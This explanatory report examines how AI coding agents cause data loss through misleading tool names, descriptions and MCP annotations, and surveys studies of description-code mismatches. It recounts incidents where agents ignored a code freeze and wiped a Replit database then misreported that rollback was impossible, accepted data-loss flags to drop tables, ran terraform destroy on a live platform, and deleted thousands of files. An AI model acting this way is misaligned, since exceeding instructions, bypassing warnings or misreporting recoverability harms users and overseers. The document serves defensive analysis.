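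A person choosing a server may read a directory's summary instead of the developer's description, and the summary can be wrong in the other direction, making a recoverable deletion sound permanent. Glama's *trash_message* page mentions using the tool "to permanently remove unwanted emails", although the developer describes it as moving mail to the trash and the code does so. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents' tool calls, writes on its *deleteItem* page that "there is no undo" for a Drive tool, although the tool's own description says items can be restored from the trash. A user who reads the summary and a model that reads the tool's description could therefore start with opposite beliefs about the same tool.

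### When the service changes and the description does not

Removing a project from Roboflow, software for building computer-vision models, was permanent until May 2026. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) announced that removed items would instead go to a trash for 30 days. The change applied to the website, API, Python library and command-line program.

Suppose a developer had published an MCP tool in April with the description "Permanently deletes a project." In June the tool would still send Roboflow the same request, but its description would be wrong. Comparing the description with the tool's code would not reveal the error, because neither had changed. To find it, the developer would have to notice Roboflow's announcement or test a deletion.

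Like Railway's outdated sentence about permanent deletion, the error mainly hurts people who need data gone. A customer who had promised to erase photographs of people could leave the photographs in the trash for another 30 days.

Roboflow's new deletion isn't fully reversible either. Removing a project or version also cancels any training job running on it. The announcement explains that users can restore the deleted items but mentions no way to resume a cancelled job. If the updated description mentioned only the 30-day trash, it would still leave out the cancellation, which could lose someone hours of training.

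QueryPie, which offers Gmail tools for agents, lists a `delete_email` tool in its earlier documentation and describes it as permanently deleting an email. In a later version, QueryPie renamed the tool `trash_email` and made it move the message to the trash. Renaming a tool can break scripts that use the old name, but a developer is more likely to notice a broken script than a change in behaviour under the same name.

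### Names, effects and routes to recovery

| Operation | Plain meaning of the name | Actual effect | Route to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's Delete button | Get rid of the message | Moves it to the trash | The user, for 30 days |
| Gmail `messages.trash` | Put the message in the trash | Moves it to the trash | The user, for 30 days |
| Gmail `messages.delete` | Get rid of the message | Erases it at once | None for the user; an organisation's administrator may have 25 days |
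| Drive `files.update` with `trashed` set to true | Change the file | Moves it to the trash, along with the contents if it is a folder | The owner, for 30 days |
| Drive `files.delete` | Get rid of the file | Erases it at once, along with the user's own items inside if it is a folder | None for the user; an organisation's administrator may have 25 days |
| S3 `DeleteObject`, versioning off | Get rid of the object | Erases it | None within S3 |
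| S3 `DeleteObject`, versioning on, no version ID | Get rid of the object | Hides it behind a delete marker | Remove the marker while the older version still exists |
| S3 `DeleteObject` with a version ID | Get rid of one version | Erases that version | None within S3 |
| `git rm`, then a commit | Remove the file | Removes it from disk and from the new commit | Take it from an earlier commit |
| `git restore` on an edited file | Bring back what is missing | Replaces the text on disk with the version in the index | None within Git for edits never staged or committed |
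| `git clean -f` | Tidy up | Erases untracked files | None within Git |
| `git reset --hard` | Go back to a known state | Discards uncommitted edits and can drop commits from a branch | The reflog for dropped commits; none within Git for edits never staged or committed |

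## Commands whose names do not mention deletion

`git restore` can erase an afternoon's edits, although its name suggests the opposite. AI agents have done far more damage with commands whose names are just as mild, such as "push" and "reset". They have also run openly destructive commands that affected more than anyone expected, because the target depended on a file or folder nobody had checked.

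### Replit and the push that seemed safe

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", and an instruction file for the agent included the line "No more changes without explicit permission." The agent ran a database command anyway. On 18 July Lemkin posted on X that it had deleted the entire database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

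The main evidence for which command ran is the agent's explanation, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary, the agent saw an empty database, "panicked" and assumed that the push would be safe. That points to a schema push, a command that changes a database's structure to match the structure described in the code, but it does not establish the exact command or its options. In the lines that Tom's Hardware quoted, the agent mentioned only "database commands".

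The order of events is also odd. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the push did not empty it. The agent may have misread a query or looked at the wrong database, and then destroyed the real data while trying to fix a problem that did not exist. A log of the commands could settle this, unlike an explanation that a model wrote afterwards.

The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. He believed it and posted "No ability to rollback". But Replit had backups. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, described "a one-click restore for your entire project state", according to Dhaka Stream, and Lemkin later said the agent had been wrong about the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that covered "any database changes". The same passage describes the rollback as affecting the "development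 environment", so a customer could still have doubted that it would restore production data. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the conversation with the agent.

By its own account, the agent misjudged what a push would do, so the command's name or description may have misled it. Nobody asked Lemkin to approve the command, so the name did not mislead him, but he was later misled about whether the data could be recovered. A customer who wrongly believes that data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or give up on it, so an agent needs accurate information about restoration both before and after a deletion. Better wording would not have enforced the freeze, because the freeze was an instruction to the agent and Replit's software evidently did not block the command.

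### How a push can drop tables

A database's schema describes its tables and columns. Programmers usually keep a copy of the schema with their code, and a push changes the database to match that copy. The push creates any tables the database lacks, but it may also drop tables that the code doesn't describe, which deletes them and all their rows.

Suppose a colleague added an `invoices` table last week, and an agent runs a push from an older copy of the code:

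```text
Schema in the code     Database before     Database after
customers              customers           customers
orders                 orders              orders
                       invoices            (dropped)
```

The agent never typed the word `invoices`, and it may have run the command only to add a column to `orders`. Renaming a column carries a similar risk, because a tool that compares only the old and new structures may treat the old name as a column to drop and the new name as an empty column to add.

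Will Madden leads the engineering team behind Prisma, a widely used library for working with databases. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), he says developers should use `prisma db push` and a rival library's `drizzle-kit push --force` only on test databases. He writes that both commands look to an agent like a fine way to update a live database.

Such tools often stop and warn when a push would lose data, but the warning can include instructions for bypassing it. Madden quotes one error message that reads "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to get the command to succeed may take this as the next step. According to Madden, an agent asked to add a new field dropped 87 tables this way. The project's `.env` file, which holds connection settings, pointed at the production database, and the tool did not check for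 this. Madden is the only source for this account, and he does not identify the developer or mention whether anyone recovered the data.

"Push" could have misled an agent that knew nothing else about the command, but the flag's wording, "accept data loss", makes the danger clear. If Madden's account is right, the agent had this warning and went ahead, perhaps because it believed the database was a test copy with nothing worth keeping.

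### Prisma's reset command and its check for agents

`prisma migrate reset` is meant for a developer who wants to start a test database from scratch. An instruction file for agents, skills.sh's *prisma-cli-migrate-reset* (2026), opens with the summary "Resets your database and re-applies all migrations." Migrations are saved steps that build up a database's structure. Further down, the file explains what the command does:

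1. It drops the database or, if it cannot, deletes all the tables and data.
2. It creates the database again.
3. It applies the migrations.
4. It runs a seed script, which loads starting data, if the project has one.

A warning that all data will be lost follows the list. A developer who copied only the opening summary into a tool description would leave out the most important fact. Every table is also back in place afterwards, so an agent that checked only whether the tables existed would find nothing wrong, even if they were all empty.

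Older versions of Prisma made the problem worse by suggesting a reset whenever the database got into a state they could not manage. Madden says version 6.5 stopped offering one. In August 2025, a month after Lemkin's loss, version 6.15 added a check for AI agents. According to Prisma's guidance for agents, it can detect several, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If Cursor tries to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, the command fails and the agent sees the message "Prisma Migrate detected that it was invoked by Cursor", followed by instructions to stop, explain what it was about to do and why it is irreversible, and wait for the user's explicit consent.

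According to the reference page for Prisma 7, the agent must also confirm whether the database is for development or production. Once the user has agreed, the agent sets the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` (a named value that programs can read) and runs the command again.

This is much better than a bare `--force` option, because the agent learns what the command will destroy when it tries to run it. But the agent also sets the variable that records the user's consent, and the page describes no check that the user gave it. An agent that adds `--accept-data-loss` because an error message mentions it might set this variable for the same reason, falsely claiming that the user consented. The question about development or production is also a weak safeguard, because the agent may be wrong about which one it is working on. At PocketOS, the agent believed it was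 deleting a staging volume. If the agent tells a user that a database is only for testing, the user will probably say yes.

Prisma removed the reset command in Prisma 8, released after Madden's July 2026 post. The new `db update` command stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. Passing `-y` accepts only those operations, unlike the old options, which Madden calls "blank cheques". An agent can still pass `-y` without asking anyone. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from connecting directly to the database and running any command.

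He also argues that warnings don't work on agents and that toolmakers should remove the dangerous commands. His post, which promotes a product that does this, supports the claim with incidents rather than measurements. The incidents show that agents sometimes override warnings, but not how often warnings stop them, because people don't post about the times an agent stopped.

Madden's least obvious example is planning a migration. To work out what a database should look like, older versions of Prisma replay its history in a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, which they wipe without asking at the start of every run. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to supply an address. If the developer pastes in the address of the real database, Prisma erases that database when planning a change. Prisma's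 documentation warns about this, but planning a migration doesn't sound like something that could delete data.

Madden writes that in late July 2026 a developer using Supabase found every production table empty ten minutes into a session with an agent. Madden presents this as a shadow-database accident, and developers who host on Supabase configure the shadow database by hand. But he does not report the command or the settings, so the cause is his inference.

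### Terraform destroy and the replaced state file

The name `terraform destroy` makes it clear that the command is destructive. When an agent ran it on Alexey Grigorev's systems in February 2026, the misunderstanding was about what it would destroy.

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates, changes and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. Its state file records the real servers, networks and databases that belong to the configuration. Without this file, Terraform treats everything in the configuration as not yet built.

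Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran `terraform apply`, which carries out the configuration, Terraform began building a second set of infrastructure. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. He asked the agent to find these duplicates and delete nothing else.

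The agent began removing them through AWS's command-line program. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent continue.

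Unless its user narrows the target, `terraform destroy` removes everything that the current state file lists. The same two words would have had different effects at different points in the evening:

| Point in the evening | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would have removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first `apply` | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev cancelled the `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
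| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The agent's reasoning would therefore have been sound an hour earlier. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains only part of it. The missing file led to the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the platform until that file was restored.

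The course platform was exposed to deletion because Grigorev had earlier added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the courses, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep them separate. If he had, there would have been no reason for the new site's state file to list the course database.

The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automatic snapshots disappeared too, which Grigorev had not expected. An event log showed that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. He paid for a higher level of support to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support staff told him that AWS had received a request to delete everything, then found a snapshot that he could not see in his account.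 They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Like Crane at PocketOS, Grigorev could not reverse the deletion himself and depended on the provider having a copy.

The command's name made clear that it would delete something, but not how much or what would happen to the snapshots. Grigorev probably understood the command in general. The introduction to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, notes that he covers Terraform in his own courses. The agent's explanation misled him by describing the resources he wanted deleted rather than the ones in the state file. It is unclear whether the agent overlooked the change of file or misunderstood its effect. Grigorev's account is the only source for the sequence of events.

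By default, `terraform destroy` lists everything it is about to remove and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation. Reading a list that included the course database would have told him more than any description of the command could. He now reads every plan himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, so another `destroy` can't delete them along with the database.

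### The copy that contained the originals

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim and noted that the post had since disappeared. Other news reports also rely on the developer's account, and nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

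*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026; the quoted words mean "I broke something") gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The news reports describe what this script did but do not include its code.

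The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that has no contents of its own and leads to another folder elsewhere on the disk. Developers can use them to make a large set of files appear in two places without storing it twice. In this invented example, the mirror's `data` folder is a junction:

```text
C:\project\data\prices.csv            the original file
C:\mirror\data  ->  C:\project\data   a junction
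C:\mirror\data\prices.csv             the same file, by another path
```

Deleting the junction itself removes the pointer and leaves `prices.csv` alone. But a script that treats `C:\mirror\data` as an ordinary folder will delete the files inside it, including the original `prices.csv`. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions into the live project and erased the files there.

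The script logged 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the rest to the live project. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which holds a project's local history, so the usual Git methods for recovering committed files no longer worked. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable, and neither report mentions the developer recovering any files.

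The agent wrote the deletion code itself, so no tool's name or description misled anyone here. If any word misled the agent, it was "mirror", which suggests a separate copy that is safe to delete. The agent needed to know how the folders on that disk were linked, and it could have found out by checking for junctions before deleting anything.

Antipov points out that Claude Code has a sandbox, which limits the files its commands can reach, but that the built-in version does not work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux layer. The sandbox might not have helped anyway, because the agent's job was to work on this project and it would probably have had permission to change the files it deleted. An independent backup would have protected them.

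Two forum posts describe similar unexpected losses, each based on one user's account. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to move some source code from drive C to drive D, and lost about 240 GB. The user had earlier redirected personal folders such as Downloads and Documents to drive D, so a misleading path may have contributed, but this is a guess without the exact command. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user reports that after a request to sync a code repository in May 2026, the agent deleted large parts of a live Windows server. The agent was running with administrator rights, so Windows was unlikely to block the deletions.

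The exact command is known in a smaller case from November 2025, which Docker, a company that makes software for isolating programs, retells from a public bug report. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder whose name was a single tilde, `~`. It later tried to clean up with this command:

```console
$ rm -rf ~
```

`rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent was trying to remove a stray folder called `~` from the project, but on Linux and macOS an unquoted tilde is also shorthand for the user's home folder. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaced the tilde with the home folder's path before `rm` started, so `rm` deleted the user's own files. The agent could have removed the stray folder safely with `rm -rf ./~`, where `./` specifies the current folder. An approval prompt showing the original command would have been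 accurate, but a user who had just seen the `~` folder in the project could easily have approved it.

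## How often tool descriptions differ from the code

Individual incidents show that misleading wording can contribute to a loss, but they don't show how common such wording is. In a study published in June 2026, Shi and colleagues compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 publicly available MCP servers written in Python. The description did not match the code for 1,907 of the tools, or 9.93%.

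Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 have no description to compare with the code. Among the 17,030 that do, 11.20% have a description that doesn't match the code. Some of the missing descriptions may be accidents. In Python, a developer can let the MCP software kit copy a tool's description from the function's docstring, a note at the top of the code. If the developer writes no docstring, the tool has no description. A model then sees only the tool's name and parameters, which is even less information than `remove_item` provides.

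### What counts as a mismatch

Under the earlier definition, a tool is inconsistent if its function ($\Phi$) differs from the one its description claims or if it has effects ($\Psi$) that the description omits. Shi and colleagues divide these mismatches into seven types and illustrate each with an invented file-search tool. Four of the types could easily hide a deletion, and the last column of the table below applies these four to invented tools that delete something.

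| Type | Relation between text and code | File-search example | Deletion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous function | The text does not pin down one function ($\neg\exists!\,\Phi_{claim}$) | "Process local files"; the code searches them | "Manages old records"; the code deletes them |
| Wrongly claimed function | The two have nothing in common ($\Phi_{claim} \cap \Phi_{act} = \emptyset$) | "Search local files by name"; the code deletes the named file | "Archives a project"; the code erases it |
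| Undeclared function | The code does what the text describes and more ($\Phi_{claim} \subset \Phi_{act}$) | The code also searches cloud storage | "Exports a project"; the code then deletes the original |
| Undeclared change of state | A lasting change is missing from the text (it is in $\Psi_{act}$ but not in $\Psi_{claim}$) | The code first opens the folder's permissions to everyone | "Lists recent files"; the code first empties a temporary folder |

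A fifth type, overclaimed function, covers descriptions that overstate what the code does. This is dangerous when the missing part is a safeguard. The description of one real tool, which places orders on the MAX exchange, says the user will have to approve each order, but the code submits orders without approval. A deletion tool with the same fault could lead a model to go ahead, believing the user could still stop the deletion. The last two types are undeclared heavy use of computing resources and undeclared data leaks.

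Overclaiming was the most common fault:

| Main fault | Share of the 1,907 mismatches | Approximate number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | 35.4% | 675 |
| Ambiguous, wrongly claimed or undeclared function | 39.8% | 759 |
| Undeclared side effects (changes of state, resource use and data leaks) | 24.8% | 473 |

Some tools had several faults, but the researchers classified each tool by its main one. Undeclared changes of state are only part of the last row, so they were the main fault in at most 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. Many of those changes would not delete anything. For example, one real tool that is supposed to save code to a file also makes the file executable.

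The paper describes eight real tools in detail, and none of them is a deletion tool. The closest is a database tool described as "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." SQL is a language for reading and changing databases, and this tool runs any SQL command it receives and saves the result. It would therefore delete every salary record if told to, provided the database account had permission to delete. A model would be wrong to assume that "safely" means the tool blocks such commands.

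### How the checker works

The researchers used a program called DCIChecker, which first gathers the function that the server registers as a tool and follows its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that can affect something outside the program, such as `os.remove`, which deletes a file, and `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.

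The program then gives the description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks in one prompt whether they agree and in another whether they disagree. These questions are logically equivalent, but the model tends to give the answer each prompt invites. If the two verdicts differ, or if both find a mismatch but name different types, the program uses a third prompt to present the reasons for each and request a final decision. This prompt includes an instruction to consider whether an alleged mismatch is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick".

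To measure the checker's accuracy, two of the researchers independently examined 400 real tools, and a third settled their disagreements. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flags.

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only "do they agree?" | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Only "do they disagree?" | 78.80% | 100.00% |
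| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model missed more than half of the mismatches when asked only whether the description and code agreed. It found them all when asked only whether they disagreed, but it also raised many false alarms. The combined method needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools, so a developer who asks a model only once whether a description is accurate should not trust the answer much.

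### What the checker misses

The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for the full collection, because the checker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the test but only about one in nine of the tools with descriptions overall. The researchers found 5 mismatches among the 200 test tools it had passed. At the same rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full collection, and its recall there would be about 83%. With these misses added and false alarms removed, about 13% of the tools with descriptions would be inconsistent. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the number of missed mismatches could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

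The checker is worst at detecting ambiguous descriptions. In a second test, the researchers introduced 40 mismatches of each type into tools with accurate descriptions. The checker detected 26 of the 40 ambiguous ones and at least 38 of every other type. Ambiguity may therefore be more common than the results suggest. It is also the main fault in the description of `remove_item`.

Here is one way the workspace company might have written that tool:

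```python
@mcp.tool()
async def remove_item(item_id: str):
    """Removes the item with the given ID."""
    for child in store.contents(item_id):
        store.erase(child)
    store.erase(item_id)
    return "Item removed."
```

The line in triple quotation marks is the docstring, which becomes the tool's description. If the item is a folder, the loop erases its contents before the last call to `store.erase` erases the folder itself. Such a tool is inconsistent under the formal definition, but the checker's prompts are looser. Under those prompts, the model should report a permanent change of state when the description "implies read-only", which a description beginning with "Removes" does not. The model might still report the loop as an undeclared function, or it might treat the loop as a normal part of removing a folder.

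If the company replaced the loop and the last call to `store.erase` with one line, `store.move_to_trash(item_id)`, the same description would fit at least as well, and both versions could pass the check. The 9.93% therefore does not measure how often descriptions omit whether a deletion is permanent.

A tool's code may not show what a deletion does either, because a remote service can change the effect without any change to the tool, as Roboflow did. Of the 7,562 calls that the checker listed as sensitive, 3,606 were network calls. Only 344 were direct file operations, which include opening files as well as deleting them.

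### Tools, servers and calls

Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. The 183 servers with three or more mismatches accounted for 60.3% of all mismatches. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of fault. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and reuse templates. If so, someone who finds one deletion tool with an undeclared cascade should check the server's other deletion tools for the same omission.

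These figures count tools, not calls, so a tool in an abandoned project has the same weight as one that agents call thousands of times a day. The share of calls that do something the tool's description leaves out could be much lower than one in ten if popular servers have better descriptions, or higher if a few popular tools are badly described. The sample also covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working public MCP servers. Companies' private servers might have better or worse descriptions.

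### Surveys of poorly written descriptions

Two other studies from 2026 covered description quality more broadly. Both use "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor work that isn't an outright error but may cause trouble later.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers that they had collected by March 2025. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each description with its code, listed any problems and grouped similar ones together. The researchers matched the groups to existing standards for software documentation and arrived at 18 kinds of defect under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. These are the ones most relevant to deletion:

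| Defect | Cases | How it could affect a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 | Two servers both offer `delete_file`, but only one uses a trash bin |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 | A setting for permanent deletion appears to do something else |
| Unclear boundaries | 1,137 | The text leaves open whether a folder's contents go too |
| Undeclared behaviour | 931 | The tool deletes something in addition to its stated job |
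| Missing side effects | 773 | The text omits a cascade |

The last column is illustrative, since the paper does not report how many of the cases involved deletion. It also describes its counts as servers in some places and tools in others. The 773 cases of missing side effects make up about 7% of the sample if they are servers. If they are tools, they are probably a smaller share of all the tools, because one server can offer many.

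The labels are also uncertain, so the count of 773 could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues report no precision or recall for the labels. They asked a model to list problems, which resembles the one-sided prompt that gave Shi and colleagues many false alarms. Because the request was open-ended, the model may also have left out side effects that it would have reported if asked about them directly.

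The second survey, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher figure for a related defect. It covered 856 tools on 103 servers that earlier studies had used for testing. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 on any quality counted as a defect. The researchers did not compare the descriptions with code.

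| Defect | Share of the 856 tools |
|---|---|
| Unstated limitations | 89.8% |
| Missing usage guidelines | 89.3% |
| Poorly explained parameters | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Problems with examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56% |

Only 2.9% of the tools had no defect. Companies' official servers did not score significantly differently from volunteers' servers, so a well-known company's name doesn't guarantee a careful description. For example, PayPal's official server had a low-scoring description for `create_invoice` that read, in full, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

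The scoring instructions for limitations cover what a tool does not return, the boundaries of its scope and its important constraints. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a calculator that is precise only to two decimal places. One of the scoring models might count permanent deletion as an important constraint, but the instructions never mention permanence, recovery or side effects. The 89.8% therefore does not mean that nine in ten deletion tools fail to warn that data will be lost.

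A description's score on this scale therefore doesn't reliably show how safe it is. "Permanently deletes a folder and everything in it, with no way to restore them" gives a model most of what it needs to know before calling the tool. It would probably still count as defective, because the instructions give a description of one or two brief sentences a score of 2 for length. Four polished sentences about when to use a deletion tool could score well even if they left out whether anyone can restore the data.

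The scoring for parameters is also lenient. A description passes, with a score of 3, if it gives basic information about the parameters but does not explain how they change the tool's behaviour. A Google Drive tool could pass by listing `permanent` as an optional true-or-false setting without explaining that "true" skips the trash. Some of the 15.7% of tools that passed on parameters may therefore have descriptions that leave out what a setting like this does.

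The two surveys produce such different figures largely because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted side effects that a model found in the code but not in the description, while Hasan and colleagues marked down any description with little information about a tool's limits, whatever the code did. Neither survey reports separate results for deletion tools, nor do Shi and colleagues. To find out how many deletion tools have descriptions that don't state whether deletion is permanent, researchers would have to identify the deletion tools, establish what happens to the data in each case, including on remote services, and check whether the description covers it.

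## The "destructive" label in the Model Context Protocol

Before a client program runs a tool, it has to decide whether to ask the user first. A description such as "Removes the item with the given ID" is a poor basis for that decision, because software would have to interpret the prose. MCP's annotations are easier for software to use, and one of them, `destructiveHint`, marks tools that may destroy something. It can only be true or false, so it holds much less information than a good description, and most client programs behave the same way whatever its value.

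### Four labels and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since the March 2025 version of the standard. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, lists four annotations that describe how a tool behaves.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
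| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; false means that it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed set of data | True |

`destructiveHint` matters only for tools that change something, so it has no meaning on a read-only tool.

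The invented tool `remove_item` has no annotations, so a client program that follows the defaults would assume that it may destroy data and that repeating a call may do more damage. Those assumptions are sensible for `remove_item`, but the program would also have to apply them to an unlabelled weather tool. The maintainers chose these defaults to be cautious. If clients assumed that unlabelled tools were safe, they would give the least scrutiny to tools from careless developers.

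A client program that follows the defaults already treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` adds nothing. Only the reassuring labels change how the program treats a tool. Accordingly, the blog post advises developers to mark read-only tools as read-only and additive tools as non-destructive, but doesn't mention marking destructive tools as destructive. An explicit "true" still helps with less strict client programs, and the post acknowledges that programs vary in how closely they follow the defaults.

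### The dispute over trust

Reassuring labels are also the most dangerous when they are wrong. The protocol doesn't stop a server from labeling a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while the maintainers were reviewing the original proposal. He thought the labels would be very useful if they could be trusted, but wondered what a client program could do with ones it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that client programs should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

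The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint. Client programs must not trust these hints by default, but may rely on them more when there is reason to trust the server. The documentation for the protocol's C# software kit is stricter, and says client programs should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

This left the makers of client programs to answer Spahr-Summers's question. A company that runs both the server and the client program can reasonably rely on its own labels, but someone who finds a server online has much less reason to trust the labels on it. According to the blog post, most client programs treat installation as the sign of trust, so a user who installs a server has also trusted its labels, probably without knowing they exist.

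The rule also treats warnings and reassurances alike, although the risks differ. If a client program relies on a false "destructive" label, the user gets an unnecessary approval prompt, whereas a false "read-only" label may lead to data loss. To be safe, a client could therefore act on an untrusted server's warnings while ignoring its reassurances.

### Destructive does not mean permanent

`destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from additive ones. It doesn't separate permanent changes from reversible ones, which is what someone about to delete a file most needs to know. Here are the labels that three common tools might plausibly carry:

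| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the trash | False | True | True | Depends on the service | Yes, for a time |
| Erase a file | False | True | True | Depends on the service | No |
| Send an email | False | False | False | True | Usually not |

Moving a file to the trash is not a purely additive change, so on a strict reading it gets the same labels as erasing the file. Sending an email only adds a message, so it counts as non-destructive even though the sender usually can't take it back. A client program that relied on `destructiveHint` alone would interrupt the user before a reversible deletion but not before an irreversible email. It could catch the email by checking `openWorldHint` too, but no combination of the four labels would distinguish moving a file to the trash from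 erasing it.

A developer might instead mark the trash tool as non-destructive, reasoning that the user loses nothing. That would spare the user a prompt, but it stretches the definition, which reserves "false" for tools that only add things. If "only" is taken literally, renaming a file is destructive too.

The other labels leave room for disagreement too. *Tool Annotations*, a page from the sales software company Outreach, marks all the company's tools as open-world because they reach its own backend. An example from the web framework Nuxt marks a tool that deletes user accounts as closed-world. According to the Model Context Protocol post, "external" can mean different things depending on where a server runs. The correct value of `idempotentHint` also depends on the service. It would be false for the CData tool described earlier, because the first call moves a file to the trash and the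 second erases it.

Nuxt's example sets all four labels and has the description "Delete a user account". A model or user who saw all of this still wouldn't know whether the account's documents are also deleted, or whether anyone can restore the account and, if so, who.

A label also covers a whole tool, though the danger may depend on the individual call. A Google Drive tool with a `permanent` parameter can trash a file or erase it, but it has only one `destructiveHint`. PMCP SDK's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a guide to a software kit for building servers, shows a tool named `query`, described as "Execute SQL" and labeled read-only. The label is accurate only if something behind the tool rejects commands that change data. Without such a check, the tool could delete a table while the client program treated the call as harmless.

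The labels don't help an agent recover from a mistake either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a study of what goes wrong when agents carry out long jobs through other companies' tools, notes that no annotation describes how to reverse a call or how to find out whether it took effect. A server could offer both `remove_item` and `restore_item` without any standard label connecting them. If an agent lost the reply to a deletion, no label would point it to a way of checking what had happened. `idempotentHint` would indicate only whether it was safe to try again.

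### How often servers set the label

Trofimov and Novikov also counted how often servers use these labels. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. About half, 9,234, had a remote address, and the researchers requested a list of tools from each of these without calling any of the tools. In total, 4,838 servers returned 98,291 tools.

Of these tools, 65.8% had a value for `destructiveHint`, but on most of them it did not apply because the tool was also labelled read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and only 3.1%, about 3,000 tools, had one that marked the tool as destructive. Roughly three-quarters of the labels that applied therefore marked the tool as non-destructive.

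One publisher, `pipeworx-io`, distorts the totals. It runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 44,227 (45.0%) of the tools, and each of its tools has all four labels.

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Any value for `destructiveHint` | 65.8% | About 38% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
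| A `destructiveHint` that marks the tool as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

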